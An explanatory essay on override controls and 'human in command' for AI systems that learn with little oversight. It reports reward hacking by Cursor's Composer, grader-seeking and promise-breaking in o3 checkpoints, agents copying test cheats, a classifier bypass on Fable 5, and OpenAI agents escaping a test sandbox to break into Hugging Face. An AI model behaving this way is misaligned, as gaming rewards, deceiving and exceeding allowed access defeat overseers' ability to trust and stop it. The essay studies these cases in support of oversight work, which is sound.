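# Can AI systems that learn with little human oversight be made to fail safely? Override controls and human command

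## What do "failing safely" and "human in command" mean?

An AI system fails safely when a fault or a bad decision leaves it in a condition where it does no further harm. Engineers have required this of lifts and railway signals since the nineteenth century. It is harder to achieve in systems that learn, because their behaviour comes from training rather than being written by an engineer, and in many cases nobody has reviewed it. One European answer, known since 2017 as "human in command", is that people decide whether, when and how to use a system, and can overrule or withdraw it.

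### How a system learns with little oversight

One way to train a model is to have it imitate worked answers to questions, written by people or a stronger AI system. In learning with little oversight, people instead set the goal or the reward but do not review most of what the system tries or learns. The three main forms, which developers often combine, are reinforcement learning, practice on tasks the system makes for itself, and updating after release.

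Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A language model writes an answer to a problem, a program scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The aim is to maximise the average of r(y, a), where y is the model's answer, a is the correct one and r is the score for the match. The score doesn't depend on the reasoning that led to y, so a lucky guess earns the same mark as a sound derivation of the same answer. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this outcome-only feedback with methods that make a model imitate each intermediate step.

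Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trained its coding model Composer 2.5 partly in this way. The model received a program with a feature missing, had to rebuild the feature, and earned a reward if the program passed its tests. According to Pulse 2.0's *Cursor*, a trade-press report, the company found that in one instance the model had used reverse engineering to earn the reward, which the exercise was not meant to allow. Staff can see the tests, the scores and any attempts they choose to open, but they can't tell from a score alone how the model earned it. Jackson, Trapani and two colleagues at Cursor write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that in simulated training, "a model that cheats simply posts a higher score".

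A system can also practise against itself or on tasks it creates. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) places AlphaZero, an early success, at the start of this line of work. AlphaZero became strong at board games by playing against itself. The rules of a game determine who has won, so no person has to grade a move. Zhao and colleagues applied the idea to language models. Their model writes small programming puzzles, each made of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. It then tries to solve them, and a code executor runs the program to determine the right answer.

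The model also gets a reward for setting good puzzles. It attempts each puzzle several times, and the reward is one minus its success rate, except that a puzzle it always or never solves gets nothing. A puzzle solved one time in four therefore gets 0.75, and one solved three times in four gets 0.25. No person needs to read the puzzles or the answers. The resulting system scored 1.8 points higher, on average across coding and mathematics, than earlier models that had learned from tens of thousands of human-curated examples. With one base model, Llama-3.1-8B, it occasionally produced chains of reasoning that worried Zhao and colleagues, who named this the "uh-oh moment" and called for safety-aware training.

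Puzzles with a single checkable answer cover only a narrow range of tasks. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) extended self-made practice to agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through tools, accounts or machines. One model, the proposer, explores and acts in a simulated environment, saving snapshots along the way and at the end. It then writes a task that is solved by reaching the same final state. A solver attempts the task without seeing the snapshots. It earns full marks for reaching the final state, and otherwise its score is the fraction of the intermediate states it reached.

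On AppWorld, a test built from simulated everyday apps, an agent trained only on tasks that people had not written completed 59.67% of the test tasks, compared with 62.65% for one trained on human-written tasks. The approach is attractive because it reduces human work. Liu and colleagues cite five months of human effort to produce AppWorld's own data. People still chose the environment, the formula for the reward and a few rules that discard malformed tasks, but they did not write the training tasks or the individual checks for success.

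A model can also keep learning after release. Cursor serves a version of its Composer model to customers, converts their reactions into reward signals and uses these to adjust the weights. It then runs automated tests on the new version and releases it if it passes. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor also retrains Tab, its simpler code-completion tool, on how users respond to its suggestions. Each round of release and data collection for Tab takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Staff see aggregates, such as the share of the model's edits that remain in customers' code, but they do not see in advance which behaviours the next round will reinforce.

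Jackson and colleagues describe two unintended habits that Composer learned in training. Composer works by calling tools, for instance to read a file, and the training process originally discarded any example with an invalid call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Editing rates would have dropped steeply if monitoring had not revealed the pattern. Staff corrected the reward in both cases. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, since each attempt becomes in effect a bug report. That is a fair argument for learning from real users, but it depends on users noticing the problem and on the harm being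 small enough to repair.

### Override, stop and safe state

An override is any means by which a person or an independent device can overrule, limit or halt a system's action. Examples include a speed limiter and a bank's refusal to release a transfer above a set sum. A stop, popularly called a "kill switch", is an override that ends the operation of all or part of a system. A system is in a safe state when it can be left as it is without causing further harm. In a fail-safe design, a fault leads to a safe state.

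A lift is usually safe when its power is off. Electric current holds the brake open against springs, so if the current fails, the springs close the brake and the car stops. The passengers may be stuck for a while, but they are unhurt. A separate governor grips the rails if the car runs too fast, regardless of the main controller's instructions, so it acts as an override that doesn't need a human. Stopping is not always safe, though, because a lift stuck between floors is dangerous if the building is on fire.

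An aircraft in flight is the opposite case, because cutting the engines and flight computers at cruising height would endanger the passengers. The safe state is stationary on the ground, perhaps an hour away, and someone or something has to fly the aircraft until then. Pilots who distrust the autopilot can stop that one part of the system safely only because they are ready to take the controls themselves. Where no pilot is available, engineers may provide a simple, well-tested fallback controller that takes over when the learned one approaches a limit.

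Unlike the lift, software isn't always safe once it stops, because stopping can leave a task half done. Suppose an agent pays a supplier and then marks the invoice as settled. If someone stops it between those steps, the money has gone but the books still show a debt, and the next clerk or agent to read them may pay again. The only safe outcomes are that the payment is both made and recorded, or that it is reversed. Database designers solved this problem long ago within a single database by grouping steps so that either all of them take effect or none does. An agent that works across a bank, an email account and an accounting system usually has no such guarantee.

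None of these conditions is free of risk. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns against treating safety as binary, since every system carries some risk. A "safe state" is therefore one that is safe enough for the circumstances, and somebody has to judge what is enough.

Learning also complicates what counts as failure. A classic fail-safe responds to a fault, such as a cut cable or a dead sensor. The National Academies also describe an international standard, ISO 21448, for the risks that remain when a system operates as intended but meets a situation beyond its abilities. Composer's needless questions are closer to this second kind of risk, because no component had broken and the model was doing what it was rewarded for. A device that responds only to faults would not have stopped it. Somebody had to notice the falling rate of edits and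 decide that it had fallen too far. The trigger is the evidence or signal that is enough to justify a stop, and it can be much harder to specify for learned behaviour than for a broken cable.

Unlike a lift, a learning system might learn from its emergency stops if the interruptions affect the rewards it goes on to collect. Researchers call such a system interruptible when past interruptions do not lead it to resist or seek further ones.

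### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Three phrases describe how people oversee an AI system. With a human in the loop, a person makes or approves each decision, as when an AI agent drafts payments and a clerk releases each one. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when the clerk monitors outgoing payments and can freeze the account. With a human in command, people decide beforehand whether and how to use the system, and they can overrule it or take it out of service. A firm in command decides whether the agent may pay suppliers at all, up to what sum, and who oversees it. The firm might put a clerk in the loop for large payments and on the loop for small ones.

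In EU policy, the phrase "human in command" goes back to the EESC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an opinion of the European Economic and Social Committee. The committee is an advisory body of employers, trade unions and other civil-society groups, and its opinions are not binding. It took up the subject on its own initiative, and Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of its Workers' Group, steered the text through as rapporteur. Members adopted the opinion on 31 May 2017 by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions, according to the Polish edition, the EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017).

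Muller's formula was that "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times". In the EESC press release *Artificial Intelligence*, Muller said that this went beyond technical control and that people should also command "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives", including which jobs, care and medical decisions they hand over. The opinion applied the same phrase to workers, who were to keep autonomy and control when working with AI.

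The kill switch is only a small part of the text. The EESC noted that some experts wanted a kill switch or reset button for a superintelligent system that had escaped control, but added that talk of superintelligence was overshadowing debate about the AI already in use. The EESC itself called for systems to enter use only if they meet specific safety requirements, and for society to determine which decisions AI may make and when a person must step in. It also asked what happens to safety when a system keeps learning after release, nearly a decade before Cursor was shipping a new version of Composer every few hours.

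In 2018, Agence Europe reported Muller's view that human command should depend on how risky a decision is. People should make high-risk decisions themselves, perhaps with a machine's help, but a machine could make other decisions if a human could explain its reasons. This condition is hard to meet for a model whose training rewarded only outcomes.

In June 2018, the European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked it for ethics guidelines (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). The group's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, published in April 2019, define all three terms in the passage on *Human Agency and Oversight*. "In the loop" means that people can intervene in every decision cycle, which the group thought "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable". "On the loop" means that people can intervene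 during the design cycle and monitor the system in operation, which is slightly weaker than the common idea of a watcher who can step in at any moment. "In command" keeps the breadth of Muller's version, meaning that people can oversee the system's whole activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it.

The committee had recommended human command as the general approach to AI, whereas the expert group offered it as one of three ways to achieve oversight. Because the guidelines join the three with "or", a developer could claim to meet the oversight requirement by pointing to a monitoring screen. The guidelines set a separate requirement for technical robustness and safety, under which the European Commission lists a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.

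The EESC replied in October 2019 with *Human-centric artificial intelligence*. It was pleased that the Commission had adopted some of the principles it had first raised, and it added practical ones. It said workers should learn how to stop machines in an emergency (the "emergency brake principle") and people should stay free to decide differently from the AI. It also doubted that oversight alone could settle who is responsible when something goes wrong, and wanted rules that assign responsibility to people or companies. The EU's AI Act later included a stop requirement for high-risk systems.

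### The claim in three parts

Applied to systems that learn with little oversight, the human-in-command position is that people can make them fail safely if they have working override controls, transparent safety frameworks, and a demonstration in advance that failure will be safe. The 2017 opinion called for early forms of all three: control at all times, systems that people can understand and check, and safety requirements that come before use.

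Override controls are the physical and organisational means of limiting or halting a system from outside it. There must be a safe state for the system to go to, and the person or device in charge must act in time to help. The system does not fail safely if it can get round the control or does its damage faster than anyone can respond.

A safety framework is a developer's published statement of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It matters for overrides because people need a reason to stop a system, and the developer often holds the evidence. Customers and regulators who do not know what a company has measured are poorly placed to judge when to pull a system out of service. Publishing a framework does not make it true or binding, so its value depends heavily on who checks it.

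The strictest of the three demands is that developers show, before people rely on a system, that it reaches a safe state when something goes wrong. They would usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A lift's safety case can rely on a design that stays the same for decades, but the safety case for a model that its maker may replace several times a day has to cover versions that do not exist yet or rely on safeguards that the learning cannot alter.

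## Why would a system that learns with little oversight need an override?

The argument for an override predates most of the machines it now applies to. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) set out to refute the popular belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it, and that people can therefore always interfere with what the machine does. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines.

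His counterexample was a program that played checkers. Simple versions gave fixed weights to features of a position, such as pieces lost and freedom to move, and picked the move with the highest total. A learning version also reviewed past games and adjusted its weights towards those associated with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it, using weights that nobody had chosen.

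Wiener worried most about speed. If a machine acts faster than people can follow, they may understand what it did only after it has finished, and so "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the patient can't stand up because they can no longer sense their body's position. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner could stop it at any time, but goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

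He concluded that people who start a machine they can't effectively interrupt need to be certain that they have given it the purpose they truly want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". Anyone who is unsure of the purpose should therefore either keep the ability to interrupt the machine or not start it.

The modern argument is that nobody can be that sure about a system that learns with little oversight. It has four premises: nobody writes learned behaviour down in advance, the reward only approximates what people want, approval given before release becomes less reliable as the system or its surroundings change, and people cannot review everything the system does. If all of these hold, people will discover some faults only once the system is in use, so they must still be able to correct it then. The argument also assumes that some of those faults would be serious enough to be worth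 correcting, which is more plausible for an agent that moves money than for one that suggests film titles.

### Unwritten behaviour and imperfect rewards

An engineer can look at a lift's drawings to see what it will do when its cable breaks. The nearest equivalent for a trained model is its weights, but nobody can read those as a list of what the model will do. The difference from ordinary software is partly one of degree, because ordinary software surprises its programmers too. But a programmer can usually trace a surprise to particular lines and rewrite them, whereas Cursor had to change the reward and train again when its coding model learned to make invalid tool calls.

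The reward is another weak point. A grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers, calculates the reward from whatever it can measure. When the highest-scoring answer differs from the one people want, training pushes the model towards the higher score. A model might even learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. As long as the grader rewards the right thing, such a model behaves exactly like one that shares its developers' aims, so ordinary tests cannot tell them apart.

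Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The team, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, changed what a model believed about its grader and measured whether its behaviour followed. They took two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards some habit f while another authority, for instance OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The second copy's documents swap the two preferences. If R is the share of answers that show the habit, the measure is:

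R(grader favours f, leadership opposes it) − R(grader opposes f, leadership favours it)

A positive result means the model's behavior matches the grader's preference. Most of the habits were trivial, such as using single rather than double quotation marks in code, so neither choice was better in itself. The team converted the rates to log-odds before subtracting so that it could compare habits that started very common or very rare.

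They applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from successive stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when its preferences clashed with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Choices changed much less over the run when the clash didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and leadership. This makes it unlikely that the later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to whatever they had read.

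The team then tested honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks and a leadership that wants honesty, but 9% of the time when those preferences were swapped. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

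These results show that reward-based training can produce grader-seeking, but not how common it is in products. The checkpoints were unfinished models, not the o3 that OpenAI released, and nearly all the tasks involved code. On two of the four main coding tests, the rise was smaller and the evidence mixed, and the team could not determine why. Tests on other models gave some support. Extra training that rewarded cheating raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model.

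### Why approval goes out of date

A regulator or customer approves the version of a system that it has examined. With Cursor's five-hour training cycle, the version in use a day later may not have been tested by anyone. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies hazard-analysis methods from other safety-critical industries to AI companies that use coding agents internally. One requirement it derives is that safeguards always match or exceed the model's actual abilities and autonomy. A single approval before release cannot guarantee that for a model that keeps improving.

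Approval can also fail because the system meets conditions it was not tested in. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of a sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a hospital software company. The tool seemed accurate when Epic validated it but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

An agent's surroundings can strongly affect its behavior even when the model stays the same. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models, fixing the designs and predictions in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents from tailoring code to the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete, so an agent that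 made the faulty test pass had cheated.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file, which showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the file, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A developer who tested the agents one at a time would have found the 7% rate but missed the effect of the shared file.

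Agents also began cheating without an example to copy. When the instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated with nothing in the file. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents in teams did so.

Vaid tested how far one cheat could spread by building 12 networks of 256 agents, planting one cheater in each network, and letting every agent see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

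The habit did not carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the rates are weak evidence about agents that book travel or pay invoices. The results still support the premise, and in a stronger form than expected. No weights changed in any of the experiments, so joining a team can by itself make an earlier approval of a model unreliable.

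### More than people can review

A person could make up for all this by checking each action before it takes effect, but for a busy agent, that would remove most of the benefit of using it. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a typical developer's controls from public documents and found that monitoring could lag 30 minutes behind agents that act much faster. They also asked whether human reviewers could keep up with the volume of code changes. Their developer is a composite, so the figures do not describe any one company.

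An AI system can read far more than a person can, and developers increasingly use models to watch other models. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the shared file went on to cheat. After a fault is found, a person or system must therefore also deal with its effects, which here meant the code that other agents could still read.

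The speed of correction also matters, because correction was much less effective after the system had accepted a cheat. When an honest agent gave a warning before the system had labelled the cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the system had accepted it. A line in the file stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

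### What the argument proves

The premises support the claim that having the option to stop a system is valuable. Let X be the value of letting the system carry on, which nobody knows at the time of release, and let stopping be worth zero. Without a stop, people can expect E[X], the average over all possible outcomes. If they can stop the system without loss and always know when to do so, they can expect E[max(X, 0)], because they end every run that would have turned out badly. This is never lower than E[X], and it is higher whenever there is some chance that X is negative.

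Suppose a firm's purchasing agent has a 95% chance of saving €10,000 a month and a 5% chance of a hidden fault that costs €100,000. The average gain is €4,500 a month. If an override let the firm halt every faulty run before it did harm, the average would rise to €9,500, so the override would be worth €5,000 a month.

Real stops are less reliable. If the firm's alarm catches only half of the faults, the average falls to €7,000. If it also halts 30% of the sound runs, the average is €4,150, which is worse than having no stop. With these numbers, the stop is worth having only if it halts fewer than about 26% of sound runs. An override is therefore valuable in principle, but a bad trigger can cancel out that value.

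The argument for an override does not establish that a person should hold it. In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the safety engineer John McDermid writes that people can override a system only if they have the time, knowledge and skill. Their knowledge should come from a source other than the system, or they may click "OK" on whatever it proposes. Where people can't meet those conditions, McDermid would use an automatic off switch, like the one that suspends trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. If switching off is dangerous, as it is for an aircraft in flight, people exercise control mainly through the earlier decision to put the system into service.

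A stop control also isn't guaranteed to work. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall reports that Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, considers a local cut-off "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable. Vermeer thinks that stopping AI globally would be almost impossible, and that companies have little incentive to use even an easy switch, since they lose money and ground to competitors when they shut a product down. Carlucci and colleagues found a similar problem in the published governance documents they studied, which name someone with authority to widen a model's deployment but nobody with authority to narrow it. Companies may have such a person internally, but outsiders can't confirm it.

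### Rival answers

Wiener's reasoning suggests that people should not use a machine if they can neither be sure of its purpose nor rely on stopping it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar drew roughly that conclusion in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules.

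Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists "precursor" traits that the bill would also ban, including a system's capacity to deceive people or modify its own functions. Developers would need approval before public release, and Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the sponsors cited as evidence an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face.

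Critics think the Sanders-Casar bill reaches too far. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen argues that AI already in use has the banned traits, by the sponsors' own account. It would be hard to show that the o3 checkpoint that made a promise and broke it was not deceptive. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) is open to a temporary pause and wants a federal AI agency, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone.

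A ban would not remove the need for overrides. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and those still running could learn unwanted behavior. The bill also depends on overrides that work, because its sponsors want developers to remove abilities such as subverting a shutdown command. A ban would make most sense for systems so dangerous that even one failure to stop them in time would be unacceptable.

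A second answer is to make systems trustworthy first, so that people rarely need to stop them. Wiener demanded this of any machine that people can't interrupt. There is also evidence that models differ. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than its OpenAI rival, so good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another.

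Proving that a model is trustworthy is the harder problem, because a model that aims to please its grader may pass an honesty test by working out that the test rewards honesty. Further training may only teach it what graders check. Højmark and colleagues' method can expose some of these models. When they checked it on models they had trained to please a known authority, it usually identified the right authority, but three of the four tests wrongly suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Results like these can justify more trust in a model, which would mainly mean that people had to stop it less often, but they don't justify giving up the ability to stop it.

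Some people would rather let capable systems act because they think human intervention adds more errors than it removes. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. They don't propose removing overrides, but their example could be extended to argue that a person who takes the wheel from a machine that drives better will usually make things worse. McDermid's University of York post lends this argument some support, since people's skills fade without regular practice and their concentration lapses.

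This is a strong objection to having a person approve every decision. It is weaker against a stop control, which only has to improve on the machine's decision when someone uses it. A driver who is worse than the car on average may still be right to halt it in front of a flooded road. A low average error rate also gives little protection against mistakes that many machines make at once, as people rarely do. Thousands of cars running the same software may all misread the same kind of road sign, and in Vaid's teams one accepted cheat was enough to lead most of the others astray.

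Kapoor and colleagues themselves favour investing in society's resilience, which they call the most neglected part of a broad portfolio of defences. Aligning models with human aims is only one part of that portfolio. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which exposes a gap in the case for overrides, because a company can switch off its own servers but not the copies of an open model that other people run. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) make a related case for critical infrastructure in the United States, where they think the adoption of AI is outpacing the ability to guard against its risks.

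Resilience limits the damage from a faulty system but leaves the system running, so it works best alongside a way to stop it. Resilience also makes stopping practical. A hospital whose staff can still plan operations without their AI scheduling system can switch it off at the first sign of trouble. If the staff have lost that ability, the hospital may have to keep a faulty system running.

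## What has stopped AI systems that caused harm?

In most recorded cases, nothing stopped the system. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, examined 1,213 incidents of harm or near harm involving AI and found no stop in 972 of them, or 80%. In the other 241, the stop was usually a decision by a company, a regulator or a court. Cut-offs built into the system accounted for only 32.

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, took the cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue maintained by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. Most entries concern harmful information, such as deepfakes, defamation and biased classification. About a tenth concern machines that act by themselves.

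### How Perez counted

The May 2026 version of the database held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop the coding rules, then had two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400. Each model read a summary and up to eight reports about each incident, without seeing the other's answers.

The models first judged whether AI was central to the harm, and the 187 incidents where it was not were excluded. For the rest, they recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Where the models disagreed, Perez decided the case personally or applied rules fixed in advance. Cases that were still doubtful were decided against the article's thesis, so a doubtful stop counted as a stop. Counting those cases as no-stops instead would raise the no-stop figure to about 86%.

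An action counted as a stop only if it interrupted the system's use, and a withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count. In 2016, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall hit a small child and kept patrolling. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez did not record this as a stop. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, did count. The 80% figure therefore depends partly on whether a coder treats an incident as a finished accident or a continuing danger.

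| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| The company or institution responsible withdrew it | 76 | 32% |
| A regulator or government ordered it | 58 | 24% |
| A court ordered it | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system worked in real time | 32 | 13% |

Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, after it began to produce racist posts. In 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence, after flight-control software had contributed to two fatal crashes. That software did not learn from data. In 2022, a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro.

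A technical cut-off that works before anyone is hurt may leave nothing to report, so the low number of cut-offs doesn't show that they work badly. The database includes near harms but does not label them, so nobody can use it to calculate how often cut-offs succeed.

### Missing authority and missing technology

Perez found no incident in which stopping the system was impossible in principle. The system was not stopped in 972 cases. In 340 of these, someone had a way to stop it but did not use it. In the other 632, no stop was available, for lack of authority in 506 cases and lack of technology in 126.

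"Missing authority" often means that an operator could have switched the system off but nobody had the power to make the operator do so. Perez's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Researchers documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, and defendants challenged it, but the courts did not halt it and no other body had the job of reviewing or withdrawing it. An example of missing technology is the 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer, killing the Tesla's driver. The car's cameras had not distinguished the trailer from the bright sky, and there was not yet a system that could have detected the danger and stopped the car.

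The balance reverses for agentic systems, among which Perez counts self-driving cars and patrol robots.

| Type of system | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share of all incidents with a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 | 18% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 23% |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 | 32% |

This suggests that a law giving someone the power to stop an agent would often achieve little unless engineers also built a way to stop it. But the sample is small, and 23 of the 30 agentic systems that lacked the technology were vehicles or robots. Only six were software agents, the kind that might pay a firm's invoices.

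Agentic systems were also stopped more often than others. Perez does not settle whether this is because people are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. Regulation may also be a reason, since self-driving cars often need a permit that an agency can suspend. California suspended the company Pony.ai's permit in 2021.

The best-supported finding is that most harmful systems kept running. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, and 83% of the 677 incidents they coded identically throughout were coded as having no stop. They agreed on feasibility in only 60% of incidents. After adjustment for chance agreement, the scores were 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. This adjustment produces low scores when most cases fall into one category, as they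 do here. However, the models sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they agreed and changed the coding of five. The models were even less consistent in judging how autonomous a system was, which weakens the comparison in the table.

The split between authority and technology depends heavily on one coding rule, which counted the gap as legal whenever the harm came from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as a deepfake. Perez reasoned that the main things missing were a legal duty for platforms to remove the content and a remedy for victims that works across borders. But according to the same coding rules, no technology can reliably screen out such content in advance, so someone else could reasonably call the gap technical.

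Perez tested the rule by reversing the 78 cases it had settled when the models disagreed. Authority's share of the gaps then fell from 80% to between 68% and 77%, depending on how those cases were reclassified. But the models had also applied the rule themselves, and both cited it in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 counted as technical gaps, authority's share would be 41%. The claim that stopping AI is mainly a legal problem is therefore much less secure than the claim that AI is rarely stopped.

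### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Perez's data end in May 2026. Over the next two months, AI systems were stopped in two cases that participants described in unusual detail. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models because it feared people would misuse them.

Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

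The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. Herrera and Nolan (2026) describe Amazon's role as almost accidental. Its researchers, they write, were stress-testing Fable 5 and got it to give restricted information about cyberattacks. According to media reports collected by Nolan (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials on Thursday 11 June.

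Accounts of the next day differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and did not explain the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the order and little more than a day after Jassy's warning.

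The suspension was also much wider than the order required. The government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need such checks. Without them, a company may have to cut off all its users to comply with an order that covers only some.

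Whether the stop was justified remains disputed. Anthropic said that the bypass had exposed only minor, known software flaws, that other public models could also find them, and that it knew of no bypass that had led to harm. Officials told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity and had not taken the matter seriously. The government never published its order or a specific finding about the danger, so outsiders have little evidence beyond Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

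On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security.

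Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the blackout "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers. Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout, so customers could use those instead.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the July case, AI agents caused the harm themselves. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must find and exploit a software flaw. It ran the models without its usual safeguards to see their full ability, in an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. Agents escaped this environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

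The following dates come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software store. OpenAI takes it offline |
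| 7 July | After repairs, OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing its source |
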